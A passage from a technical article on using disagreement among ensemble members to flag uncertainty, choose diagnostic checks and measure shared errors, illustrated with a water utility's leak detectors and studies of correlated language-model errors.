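where $\rho$ limits how much predictions change between neighbours on average, $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the least change that can fit the measurements, and $\lambda$ is small when some points are poorly connected to any measured one. The members of such an ensemble could agree about the pressure at a junction because the method smooths its predictions, whether or not the sensors contain enough information to determine it.

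Results were better in a comparison on tabular data, where *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that a deep ensemble's disagreement rose more under distribution shift than that of the two tested methods that need less computation. Sensor readings are also tabular, so a utility has reason to try using disagreement, but it should first check how disagreement responds to readings from a part of its network that was left out of training.

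### Choosing which cases to review

People can also use disagreement to decide which of a system's outputs to check first. If the town's staff can review only one alarm in ten, they want to start with the alarms that the ensemble misclassified. They could rank the alarms by disagreement or by the entropy of the mean prediction.

Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, ran simulations comparing review queues ranked by disagreement with queues ranked by entropy, with reviewers of suspected deepfake videos in mind. They kept the ensemble's classifications fixed and changed only the order of the queue. In all 40 settings, with ensembles of 3 to 50 members, ranking by disagreement placed a smaller share of the errors in the first tenth of the queue than ranking by entropy did, by 13 to 65 percentage points.

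Rearranging the formula for $D$ helps to explain this:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + D$$

Entropy includes both the disagreement among members and each member's own uncertainty. Suppose the three classifiers all give a leak a probability of 0.55 on one night, and give 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70 on another. Disagreement is zero on the first night and 0.08 nats on the second, so it ranks the second night as more uncertain. But the mean probability on the second night is 0.88. If the means are well calibrated, "leak" is wrong 45 percent of the time on nights like the first and 12 percent of the time on nights like the second, so entropy is correct to rank the first night as more uncertain.

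Disagreement might still add something to entropy, and Bernardino and Aparicio derive a limit on how much. In their model, member $m$ gives each case a score (the logarithm of its odds) of

$$a_m = y\mu + u + \varepsilon_m$$

Here $y$ is the true answer, +1 or −1, and $\mu$ is the strength of the evidence for it. The ambiguity $u$ affects all members equally and has variance $s^2$. The noise $\varepsilon_m$ is separate for each member, with variance $\tau_0^2$ in ordinary cases and a larger variance $\tau_1^2$ in shifted ones. A wide scatter of scores suggests a shifted case, in which the average score is less reliable. For a given average score, let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the probabilities of error in ordinary and shifted cases. Then

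$$0 \le q_1 - q_0 \le \frac{0.23\,(\tau_1^2-\tau_0^2)}{M s^2}$$

The scatter can at most show which type of case this is, so it cannot change the estimated probability of error by more than this gap. The gap shrinks as $M$ grows because averaging cancels the members' separate noise but leaves the ambiguity they share. With $s = 0.5$, $\tau_0 = 0.3$ and $\tau_1 = 0.9$, the gap is about 22 percentage points for three members and 1.3 for 50. A larger ensemble makes shifted cases easier to recognise, but knowing that a case is shifted is then weaker evidence that the ensemble is wrong.

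All these results come from a mathematical model and simulated cases, with no trained detector or human reviewer. The simulated members have equal skill and independent noise, while real members can have systematic faults of their own. The bound applies to an ensemble that averages scores, but the simulated ensembles averaged probabilities, which can give a different answer. For example, scores of 3, 3 and −7 have a negative mean, but the corresponding probabilities average 0.64. The size of the loss also depended on the settings, and was only 12 to 21 points in one noisier set of simulations.

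A utility can repeat the comparison on its own past alarms once it knows their causes. Even if entropy produces the better queue, disagreement still distinguishes alarms with rival hypotheses to display from alarms on which every member is equally unsure.

### When training creates or removes disagreement

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that disagreement can reflect how engineers trained the members rather than their epistemic uncertainty. The argument starts with a case where all training examples come from one region, in which the labels are coin flips. In a second region, a hidden fact determines the labels, and the first region contains no trace of it. More examples from the first region cannot reveal the fact, but a single example from the second can.

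The town has a similar problem with sensors A and B. More of the old records would not help, but one inspection on a night when only A's reading fell could. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that only data from elsewhere can. An estimate of disagreement does not show which part is present.

Young next proves that disagreement can vanish while the knowledge is still missing. Suppose the hidden fact makes the correct leak probability either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. The best single prediction is 0.5, so if training works well, every member learns to predict it and disagreement falls to zero, as in the second row of the first table. If the members instead split evenly between 0.9 and 0.1, they would disagree by about 0.368 nats, which is the true amount of missing knowledge. In an experiment with ensembles of eight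 small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the missing knowledge stayed at 0.368.

This proof requires three assumptions. The third, that the measure of disagreement is bounded, continuous and zero for identical members, holds for variance and for $D$. The other two are more demanding:

- The type of model must be able to represent the best prediction, and that prediction must be the only one that minimises the training objective on average.
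- With enough training, every random start must lead to that prediction.

These assumptions suit models trained on many simulated problems, including the answers in the second region, because the training objective then rewards a prediction of 0.5 there. They suit the town's classifiers less well, because those train once on one set of records and can fit it perfectly yet still differ when only A's reading falls. Training that rewards disagreement, such as D-BAT, also deliberately breaks the second assumption.

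Young covers the opposite situation with a second theorem, about linear models that have more adjustable weights than training records. Gradient descent then fits the records exactly, and the variance of the members' predictions for a new input $x$ is

$$\alpha^2 \lVert P x\rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random starting weights and $Px$ is the part of $x$ that the training inputs do not cover. Doubling $\alpha$ quadruples the variance, although nobody has learned or forgotten anything. Young's experiments matched the formula with a median error of 1.9 percent.

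The second factor is zero for an input that the training data fully cover and grows as more of the input lies outside them. If the true weights come from a bell-shaped distribution of scale $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$, which is proportional to the ensemble's. Disagreement then has an arbitrary size but still ranks inputs correctly by how much the model doesn't know. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against reading 0.245 nats as an amount of missing knowledge, but a weaker one against comparing tonight's disagreement with last night's.

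Practical ensembles lie between these two extremes, as Young acknowledges, so neither theorem predicts how a particular one will behave. An engineer can test how much the ranking of the anomalies depends on the training settings by retraining the members with a different starting scale or a longer training time. The design of the members can also affect how much they disagree. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) compares random forests, each of which averages many decision trees. As the number of trees per forest grows, the forests agree more closely, because each one averages out the differences among its own trees.

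### Counting votes on mobile-network records

*Unsupervised Cross-Protocol Anomaly Analysis in Mobile Core Networks via Multi-Embedding Models Consensus* (Garg and Amaral Cejas, 2026) provides vote counts from a larger application. Mobile networks use several signalling protocols, and some faults appear only when the protocols contradict one another, for example about which country a phone is in. Garg and Amaral Cejas combined each subscriber's messages for each minute into one record. Six embedding models each converted the text of every record into a list of numbers, and a separate anomaly detector for each model voted on whether the record was unusual.

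The team created anomalies by swapping one group of fields at a time between pairs of records, which produced 211,172 altered records from 8,122 originals.

| Models that flagged the record | Altered records | Original records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114,377 | 8,110 |
| 1 | 41,403 | 5 |
| 2 | 25,277 | 3 |
| 3 | 13,134 | 1 |
| 4 | 8,525 | 3 |
| 5 | 6,348 | 0 |
| 6 | 2,120 | 0 |

A flag from even one model was strong evidence of an altered record, since the models flagged 46 percent of the altered records and only 0.15 percent of the originals. The 0.15 percent may be too low, because the original records were also used to fit the detectors. Requiring more votes shortened the list to inspect but discarded many real anomalies. Only about 2 percent of the flagged records received all six votes.

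Unanimous decisions not to flag a record were much less reliable than unanimous flags. For 54 percent of the altered records, no model raised a flag, so a vote split of zero often meant that every model had missed the anomaly.

The counts also depend on how many models voted. Two of the six could not process long records, so they skipped about 74 percent of the altered records and 88 percent of the originals. Most records could therefore receive at most four votes, which helps explain why no original reached five. These two models flagged about 60 percent of the shorter altered records they did process, while each of the other four flagged about 17 percent of all altered records. A high count may therefore partly indicate a short record. Dividing by the number of models that voted, as in the formula for $W$, corrects for the missing votes but not for the two models' higher flagging rate.

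Garg and Amaral Cejas's figures also show the average distance between altered records and their originals falling from 0.27 at one vote to 0.11 at six, although they write that records with more votes lay further from their originals. This distance compares the pattern of votes on the two records, so it would be weak evidence about the records themselves either way.

### Unfamiliar car shapes

A surrogate is a fast model that imitates a slow engineering simulation. Engineers who use one need to know when to run the full simulation instead. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (CAE stands for computer-aided engineering), Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncertainty estimates can guide that decision. They trained a surrogate to predict air pressure and friction on the surface of a car, using only fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. They then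 tested it on 100 fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estates.

They compared an ensemble of five networks with dropout, which runs one network 20 times with random parts switched off, and with a method based on a Gaussian process. The first two rows below show how often the true value fell inside an interval that should contain it 95 percent of the time.

| Result | Gaussian process | Dropout | Ensemble |
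|---|---|---|---|
| Fastbacks, original intervals | 90% | 51% | 68% |
| Estates, after rescaling on fastbacks | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Correlation between uncertainty and error, fastbacks | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| ROC-AUC for recognising notchbacks | 51 | 45 | 56 |
| ROC-AUC for recognising estates | 72 | 65 | 88 |
| Increase in pressure error, fastbacks to estates | 24% | 18% | 35% |
| Increase in pressure uncertainty, fastbacks to estates | 4% | 3% | 11% |

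The ensemble's raw disagreement was much too small to serve as a margin of error. Multiplying it by a factor fitted on 100 other fastbacks corrected this, and the correction carried over to the estates better than the other methods' corrections did. The Gaussian process was better at showing where on the car the errors were largest, though most of its uncertainty came from a separate estimate of the model's typical error. No method was best at everything, so a utility should test the methods for its intended use.

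How well disagreement identified unfamiliar designs depended on how unfamiliar they were. It distinguished estates from fastbacks well but could hardly distinguish notchbacks, which are closer in shape to fastbacks. Missing the notchbacks did little harm here because the surrogate's errors on them were only slightly larger. The estates are more worrying because the ensemble's pressure error rose by 35 percent while its disagreement rose by 11 percent. A fixed scaling factor cannot close that gap because it multiplies the uncertainty for estates and fastbacks equally.

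Small ensembles also give imprecise estimates of disagreement. Tangsali and colleagues calculate that, even under ideal conditions, an estimate of spread from five members has a standard error of about 35 percent. The same formula gives 50 percent for three members, as in the town's ensemble. A utility that set its threshold from the disagreement on ordinary nights would therefore get an erratic signal. On a night unlike any in its records, the signal could also rise far less than the error in the models' predictions.

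## Choosing the next check to separate the explanations

Disagreement can warn the town's operator that the cause is uncertain, but it cannot settle whether the cause is a leak, a faulty sensor or unusual demand. The operator needs another observation, and it helps only if the hypotheses predict different results for it. Their predictions might be:

| Check | Leak | Faulty sensor | Unusual demand |
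|---|---|---|---|
| Read the flow meter at the district's inlet | high | usual | high |
| Take a portable gauge to sensor A | low | normal | low |
| Telephone the factory | tank not filling | tank not filling | tank filling |
| Read sensor A again at once | low | low | low |

The last check is the cheapest, but it cannot separate any of the hypotheses.

### Expected information gain

A system can compare checks by how much each should reduce the uncertainty about the cause, on average. This is the expected information gain, which *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) traces to the statistician Dennis Lindley:

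$$IG(q) = H(\mathcal{H} \mid E) - \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[H(\mathcal{H} \mid E, a)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the list of hypotheses, $E$ is the evidence so far, $q$ is the check and $a$ is its result. $H$ is entropy, this time with base-2 logarithms, so it is measured in bits. A yes-or-no question can reveal at most one bit.

If the three causes are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits. The flow meter has a two-in-three chance of reading high, which would leave two possible causes and 1 bit of entropy. Otherwise, only one cause remains and the entropy is zero. The average remaining entropy is 0.67 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.92 bits.

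The gauge and the telephone call also each have an expected gain of 0.92 bits, but the gains cannot simply be added together. If the flow is high, checking the gauge would gain nothing more, because a leak and unusual demand both predict a low reading. The telephone call would then gain a full bit. The system therefore has to recalculate the expected gains after every result.

The calculation needs the probability of each result under each hypothesis. The system in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* has no model of the likely answers, so it scores its questions by a simpler measure of coverage. Language models can provide some of this information. *MedClarify* (2026) uses a version of expected information gain to choose follow-up questions for patients, while *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) bases its questions on points where the candidate diagnoses differ.

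### Diagnosing a circuit from its design

When engineers know how a device works, software can calculate the predictions from the device's design. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, and de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, developed this approach, called model-based diagnosis. The software uses a description of how the parts connect and how each behaves when it works. A hypothesis is a set of parts assumed to be faulty, with all the others assumed to be working. The rule for choosing a measurement applies to any hypotheses that make predictions, whether they are sets of faulty parts, as here, or come from an ensemble of trained models.

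Both papers use a circuit with three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2). Its five inputs are 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3, connected so that each multiplier should calculate 3 × 2 = 6. A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and A2 adds those of M2 and M3. Both adders should output 12, but A1 outputs 10 and A2 outputs 12.

The software looks for conflicts, which are sets of parts that cannot all be working. There are two that contain no smaller conflict:

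- {M1, M2, A1}: if all three worked, A1 would output 6 + 6 = 12, not 10.
- {M1, M3, A1, A2}: if M1 and A1 worked, M2 must have output 10 − 6 = 4. With M3 and A2 also working, A2 would then output 4 + 6 = 10, not 12.

A diagnosis must include at least one part from every conflict, and it is minimal if removing any part would break that rule. M1 and A1 each appear in both conflicts, so either could explain the readings alone. M2 appears only in the first conflict and needs a partner from the second, which can be M3 or A2. (Pairing M2 with M1 or A1 would not be minimal.) This gives four minimal diagnoses:

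| Faulty parts | Probability | M1's output | M2's output | M3's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {M1} | 0.495 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| {A1} | 0.495 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {M2, M3} | 0.005 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| {M2, A2} | 0.005 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The probabilities are based on the assumptions that each part independently has a 1 percent chance of being faulty and that one of these four diagnoses is correct. A particular single fault is then 99 times as likely as a particular pair of faults.

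Each diagnosis predicts a definite value at each point, so the expected information gain is just the entropy of the possible results:

$$IG = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

M1's output is 4 with probability 0.495 and 6 with probability 0.505, so measuring it yields about 1 bit of information. M2's output is 6 with probability 0.99, so measuring it yields about 0.08 bits, and measuring M3's output yields about 0.05. M1's output is the best measurement because it separates the two likely diagnoses. De Kleer and Williams also include larger combinations of faults, and their figures give about 1.04 bits for M1's output and 0.09 for M2's.

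In de Kleer and Williams's example, the faulty parts are M2 and A2, whose errors cancel at A2's output. Measuring M1's output gives 6, which raises the probability that A1 alone is faulty to 0.94. They suggest that diagnosis can stop when one candidate's probability approaches a threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a misdiagnosis would have serious consequences. An engineer who stopped at 0.9 would replace a working adder. Two more measurements, of M2's and M3's outputs, raise the probability of the correct pair to 0.97. The fault is deliberately unusual, but the example shows how much a confident diagnosis can depend on the assumed fault rates.

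The method also looks only one measurement ahead, because comparing whole sequences of measurements would take too much computation.

### Choosing a label instead of a measurement

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can also guide the choice of what to learn next. In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) train a committee of models on the same labelled examples. Their algorithm finds an input that half the members label positive and half negative, then gets the correct label from a teacher. As the committee grows, the expected information gain approaches 1 bit per label, because each label eliminates half of the remaining possible rules.

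In one illustrative game, a learner must find a hidden number between 0 and 1, and a teacher says whether each guess is too high or too low. After ten guesses, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, that range is 1/1,024 of its original size. After ten random guesses it is still a sixth, on average, because many of the guesses fall outside the remaining range, where the answer is already certain. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) proves that even a committee of two can reduce its errors exponentially if the expected gain per query stays above a fixed positive amount.

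The selection stage of DivDis chooses inputs to label on a similar principle. Jensen–Shannon disagreement between ensemble members estimates how much a label would help identify which member is right.

A label gives the correct answer for a whole case, such as the fact that a leak caused a fall in pressure one night last March. It rules out ensemble members that get that case wrong, which should improve later predictions. A measurement adds one fact about the current case. If the town's models disagree about tonight's anomaly, query by committee would need its cause as the label, and the operator doesn't know the cause yet. Reading the flow meter can narrow the possible causes without a label. Once a crew has found the cause, the utility can use it as a label to retrain the models.

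### When the true cause is not on the list

Query by committee assumes that some rule available to the members labels every input correctly. The calculation for the town similarly assumes that one of the three hypotheses is true. That assumption would be false if a contractor had left a valve closed, which would lower the real pressure at A without drawing more water into the district.

The flow meter shows the usual flow, which rules out a leak and unusual demand. This leaves a faulty sensor with a probability of 1, so the operator sends a technician to replace the sensor. The sensor is working, however, so all three explanations are wrong. Checking the pressure with a portable gauge would expose the mistake, but the expected gain from that check is now zero because the only remaining hypothesis predicts a normal reading.

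The problem is general because, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains, the same model predicts a check's results and determines how useful they would be. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that if the model is wrong, a check can look highly informative but reveal little. It therefore ranks checks by their worst-case gain across all models within a chosen distance of the assumed one. Without a limit on that distance, every check's worst-case gain would be zero. Another method, in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025), can match the standard approach when the model is right and tends to do better when it is wrong. Such methods could help if the town's models are wrong about how much a leak raises the flow, but they would not add a closed valve to the list of explanations.

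Model-based diagnosis has some protection against missing the true cause because it needs to know only how each part should work, not how it might fail. Reiter considers what would happen if M2's output turned out to be 5, which none of the four diagnoses predicts. The software would replace those four with four new diagnoses, each containing three faulty parts. The true cause can still lie outside the software's hypotheses. Kuhn and de Kleer, in *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models*, describe faults in which every part meets its specification but the parts fail in combination, so blaming any set of parts would be a mistake.

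A longer list is not always practical. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, studied 9,302 emergency hospital visits for chest pain. The 15 most common diagnoses covered only 34 percent of cases, and covering half required 94 diagnoses.

### Adding an "unknown cause" option

De Kleer and Williams (1989), in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes*, give every part an "unknown mode" that makes no predictions, so no evidence can contradict it. They report that early diagnostic programs without such a mode made useless measurements or gave up when a fault was unforeseen.

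Suppose the town's system gives "unknown cause" a probability of 0.1 and each of the three named causes 0.3, and that under an unknown cause either result of any check is equally likely. When the flow meter shows the usual flow, the probability of a faulty sensor rises to 0.86 and that of an unknown cause to 0.14. The portable gauge now has an expected gain of 0.23 bits instead of zero. If the gauge shows low pressure, only the unknown cause remains, and the operator can start looking for a cause outside the list.

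The starting value of 0.1 is a judgement. If it is too low, the system will rarely test the last named cause, and if it is too high, the operator will keep running checks after the right answer is clear.

The operator also needs some idea of where to look. Cayrac, Dubois and Prade (1995), in *Practical model-based diagnosis with qualitative possibilistic uncertainty*, accept an abnormal output, such as a "noisy output" from a filter, as a hypothesis even if no known fault would produce it. In the town, given the hypothesis "unexplained loss of pressure between the pumping station and A", the operator could at least send a crew along the right pipe, where they might find the valve.

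*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system that estimates the probability of 12 diseases and of "none of these" after every test. For one patient with a severe headache, it initially gave bleeding around the brain a probability of 0.79. After a normal head scan, "none of these" became the leading option. Tests of the fluid around the brain and spinal cord then raised the probability of meningitis, the correct diagnosis, from 0.12 to 0.76. Meningitis had been on the list all along, so the high probability of "none of these" was a reason to keep testing rather than to rule out all 12 diseases.

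Across 546 patients, the correct disease ranked first in 71 percent of runs based on the history alone and 93 percent after the tests. But every patient had one of the 12 diseases, so "none of these" was never the right answer. The study cannot show whether including that option would catch a disease outside the 12.

### Cost and delay

De Kleer and Williams assume that all measurements take the same effort. In the town, reading the flow meter takes seconds, while using the portable gauge means sending someone out at night. Dividing each check's expected gain by the effort it takes would put the flow meter first.

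This ratio still doesn't account for what the operator would do with the result. Distinguishing two sensor faults is of little use if a technician would replace the sensor either way. A check for an unlikely but dangerous cause, such as a burst main under a hospital, may be worthwhile even if its expected gain is small.

Wu and colleagues tested this trade-off with ten language models on 400 of the chest-pain cases. Each model started with the information available on arrival, ordered tests at listed prices and decided when to stop. The model with the best diagnostic score also spent the least on tests, a median of $105 per patient, compared with at least $326 for the others. But it missed 30 percent of the 139 time-critical diagnoses, such as heart attacks, while a model that spent $374 missed 25 percent.

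Most of the models were weak at choosing tests. When they had to choose, they typically achieved between two fifths and four fifths of the improvement they made when given the whole record at once. Some took a normal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, as proof that the heart was not the cause. Others missed clots in the lung or tears in the aorta because, once a heart attack seemed unlikely, they never ordered the scan that could have shown them. In 45 percent of failed cases, the same model also failed with the full record, so better choices would not have prevented every error.

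The timing of a check also matters, because the measured value can change. Troponin can rise over several hours, but for the heart attacks that the models missed, their input typically included one troponin result when three were available. De Kleer and Williams assume that a measured value stays the same, which would make repeating a measurement pointless. In the town, reading sensor A again immediately would add nothing, but reading it an hour later might show that the pressure has recovered because the factory's tank is full. If the cause is a leak of 12 litres per second, the utility loses about 43 cubic metres of water in that hour, which may cost less than sending a crew to dig in the wrong place.

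## Measuring shared errors and what agreement is worth

Checks take time, and an operator is most likely to skip them when every member of the ensemble gives the same explanation. That agreement is weaker evidence if the members often make the same mistakes.

### When two members miss the same leak

Suppose two leak detectors each miss 10 percent of leaks. If their errors are independent, both miss the same leak 1 percent of the time (10 percent of 10 percent). If they tend to miss the same leaks, that rate is higher.

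To calculate it, let $E_1$ be 1 when the first detector misses a leak and 0 when it does not, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the second. The averages of $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the average of their product is the rate at which both miss. Their covariance is therefore

$$\text{Cov}(E_1,E_2) = P(\text{both miss}) - p_1p_2$$

The error correlation $\rho$ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$. Rearranging gives

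$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both detectors miss a leak is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. When one detector misses a leak, the other also misses it 55 percent of the time.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study pairs of language models. They also calculate the share of the more accurate member's errors that the other member exposes by disagreeing:

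$$C = 1 - \frac{P(\text{both miss})}{\min(p_1,p_2)}$$

For the two detectors, this share is 90 percent if their errors are independent and 45 percent at a correlation of 0.5. It can be zero even when the correlation is well below 1. If one detector misses 10 percent of leaks, the other misses 5 percent, and the first misses every leak the second misses, the correlation is 0.69.

The same formula shows what agreement is worth. Suppose two members label each event "leak" or "no leak", and each is wrong 10 percent of the time:

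| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 1% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

A single member is wrong 10 percent of the time. Agreement with a second member cuts that risk to about an eighth of its original level in the first row and to more than half in the second, and leaves it unchanged in the third. Members with more correlated errors also agree more often, so frequent agreement can result from shared errors. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) points out that the members' average error rate exactly equals their joint error rate plus half their rate of disagreement. In the second row, this is 5.5 + 4.5 = 10 percent. Once an engineer knows the members' accuracy and how often they disagree, the joint error rate adds no information.

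### How many votes a panel is worth

For a larger ensemble, the effective number of votes summarises the effect of correlation. If $k$ members have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and mean pairwise correlation $\bar\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1+(k-1)\bar\rho\big)$$

The average of $n$ independent errors has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

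$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs from the MNLI dataset followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the most common label among 100 human annotators. The judges' mean error correlation was 0.391, so their effective number of votes was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes, and the first five judges provide 90 percent of the effective votes that all nine do.

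Kohli also simulated judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, and repeated the comparison on three other tasks:

| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relation between sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
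| More plausible of two hypotheses (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two responses (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The majority did worse than the best judge on the third task, which is the closest to diagnosis, but a utility would need labelled cases to know which judge was best. Statistical methods that weight the votes helped little. Asking the judges to reason step by step on MNLI raised their mean correlation to 0.456.

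Unanimity was still informative. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9 percent of the time. But nine independent judges would have been wrong on only about 0.02 percent of the items on which they all agreed.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of sentences that people also disagree about. Such ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation, because the judges were worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of annotators chose the same label.

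### Cases that every member gets wrong

An operator who sees every member's hypothesis needs only one of them to be right. What matters then is the co-failure rate, the share of cases on which every member is wrong. Pairwise correlations cannot determine it once there are three or more members. Consider two ensembles of three detectors, each tested on 1,000 leaks:

| Leaks missed by | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
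|---|---|---|
| Exactly one detector | 180 (60 each) | 60 (20 each) |
| Exactly two detectors | 0 | 120 (40 per pair) |
| All three detectors | 40 | 0 |

In both ensembles, every detector misses 100 leaks and every pair jointly misses 40. All the error correlations are therefore 0.33, and both ensembles have 1.8 effective votes. But the co-failure rate is 4 percent in the first ensemble and zero in the second.

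A majority vote reverses the ranking. It misses 40 leaks in the first ensemble and 120 in the second, which is worse than a single detector. For three members, the majority's error rate is

$$3J - 2\beta$$

where $J$ is the average joint error rate of a pair and $\beta$ is the co-failure rate. The second ensemble is better for an operator who sees each detector's output, while the first is better if the screen shows only the majority's verdict.

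Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this gap in the information exists for any ensemble of three or more. To extend pairwise correlations to a whole ensemble, researchers have to assume something about how errors combine. A common assumption, the Gaussian copula, gives each member a hidden score on each case:

$$Z_j = \sqrt{r}\,U + \sqrt{1-r}\,\xi_j$$

Here $U$ is a factor that all members share, such as how easy the case is, $\xi_j$ is member $j$'s own noise, and $r$ is the correlation between members' hidden scores. A member errs when its score falls below a threshold determined by its error rate.

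Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that under this assumption some error remains however many members the ensemble has and however well it combines their answers. The remaining error rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is each member's error rate and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and $r$ = 0.5, it is about 3.5 percent. These are the cases in which $U$ is so low that most members err. In a very large ensemble, a few members would still be right about almost all of them, but nothing in the pattern of answers shows which ones.

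Chen tested the hidden-score assumption in June 2026 on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition problems from the MATH-500 collection. That is a co-failure rate of 5.2 percent, though the count is small and the 95 percent interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. A version of the hidden-score model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted about 2.3 percent. A simpler version with a single correlation was accurate for pairs of models by construction, but it underestimated the co-failure rate by a steadily larger margin as Chen added models.

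Chen's explanation is that some cases defeat every model at once. If a share $\pi$ of cases does so, and the members otherwise err independently at a rate $a$, the co-failure rate of $m$ members is

$$\beta(m) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,a^m$$

In the town example, every model misdiagnoses closed valves. If closed valves cause 4 percent of anomalies and each model independently gets about 10 percent of the rest wrong, the co-failure rate (the share of anomalies that every model gets wrong) is 4.1 percent with three models and 4.0 percent with ten.

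Members that are all wrong may still disagree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore separates how often models fail together from how often they then choose the same wrong answer. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 MNLI items but gave the same wrong answer on only 29. On the other 22, their disagreement could have prompted a check. The town's three models would also disagree about a closed valve.

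The co-failure rate limits the accuracy of any method that selects one of the members' answers. On MATH-500, the best single model solved 83.6 percent of the problems and at least one model solved 94.8 percent, so perfect selection would have gained 11.2 percentage points. That gain is difficult to achieve. Software that Chen trained to choose a model for each question scored 90.6 percent on a mixture of easier benchmarks, compared with 90.1 percent for the best single model.

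The form of the question also affects the co-failure rate. On a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, there were 10 that no model answered correctly. With four options and dozens of models, some model may pick the right one by luck. A low co-failure rate when models choose from a short list of causes is therefore weak evidence that any of them can recognise the true cause.

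### More accurate models share more errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42.3 and 12.7 percent. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so some agreement above the random rate is to be expected.

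Models from the same company agreed more on their errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the team accounted for company and, where known, architecture and size. The relative importance of accuracy and company differed by leaderboard. On the first, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a company with about 2 points more. On the second, the figures were about 1.4 points for accuracy and 7 for sharing a company.

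Accurate models also agree often simply because they are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of the form

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Two members that are each right 90 percent of the time on two-option questions should agree on 82 percent of them by chance. If they agree on 91 percent, $\kappa$ is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, which matches the middle row of the first table. Goel and colleagues' full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. By this measure, too, mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

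As an ensemble's members become more accurate, disagreement between them can reveal a smaller share of their errors. In an invented example, two members' error rates each fall from 20 to 10 percent, while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The rate at which both are wrong falls from 8.8 to 6.4 percent, so the ensemble is safer overall. But the share of one member's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing falls from 56 to 36 percent, so an operator who investigates only disagreements will find a smaller proportion of the mistakes.

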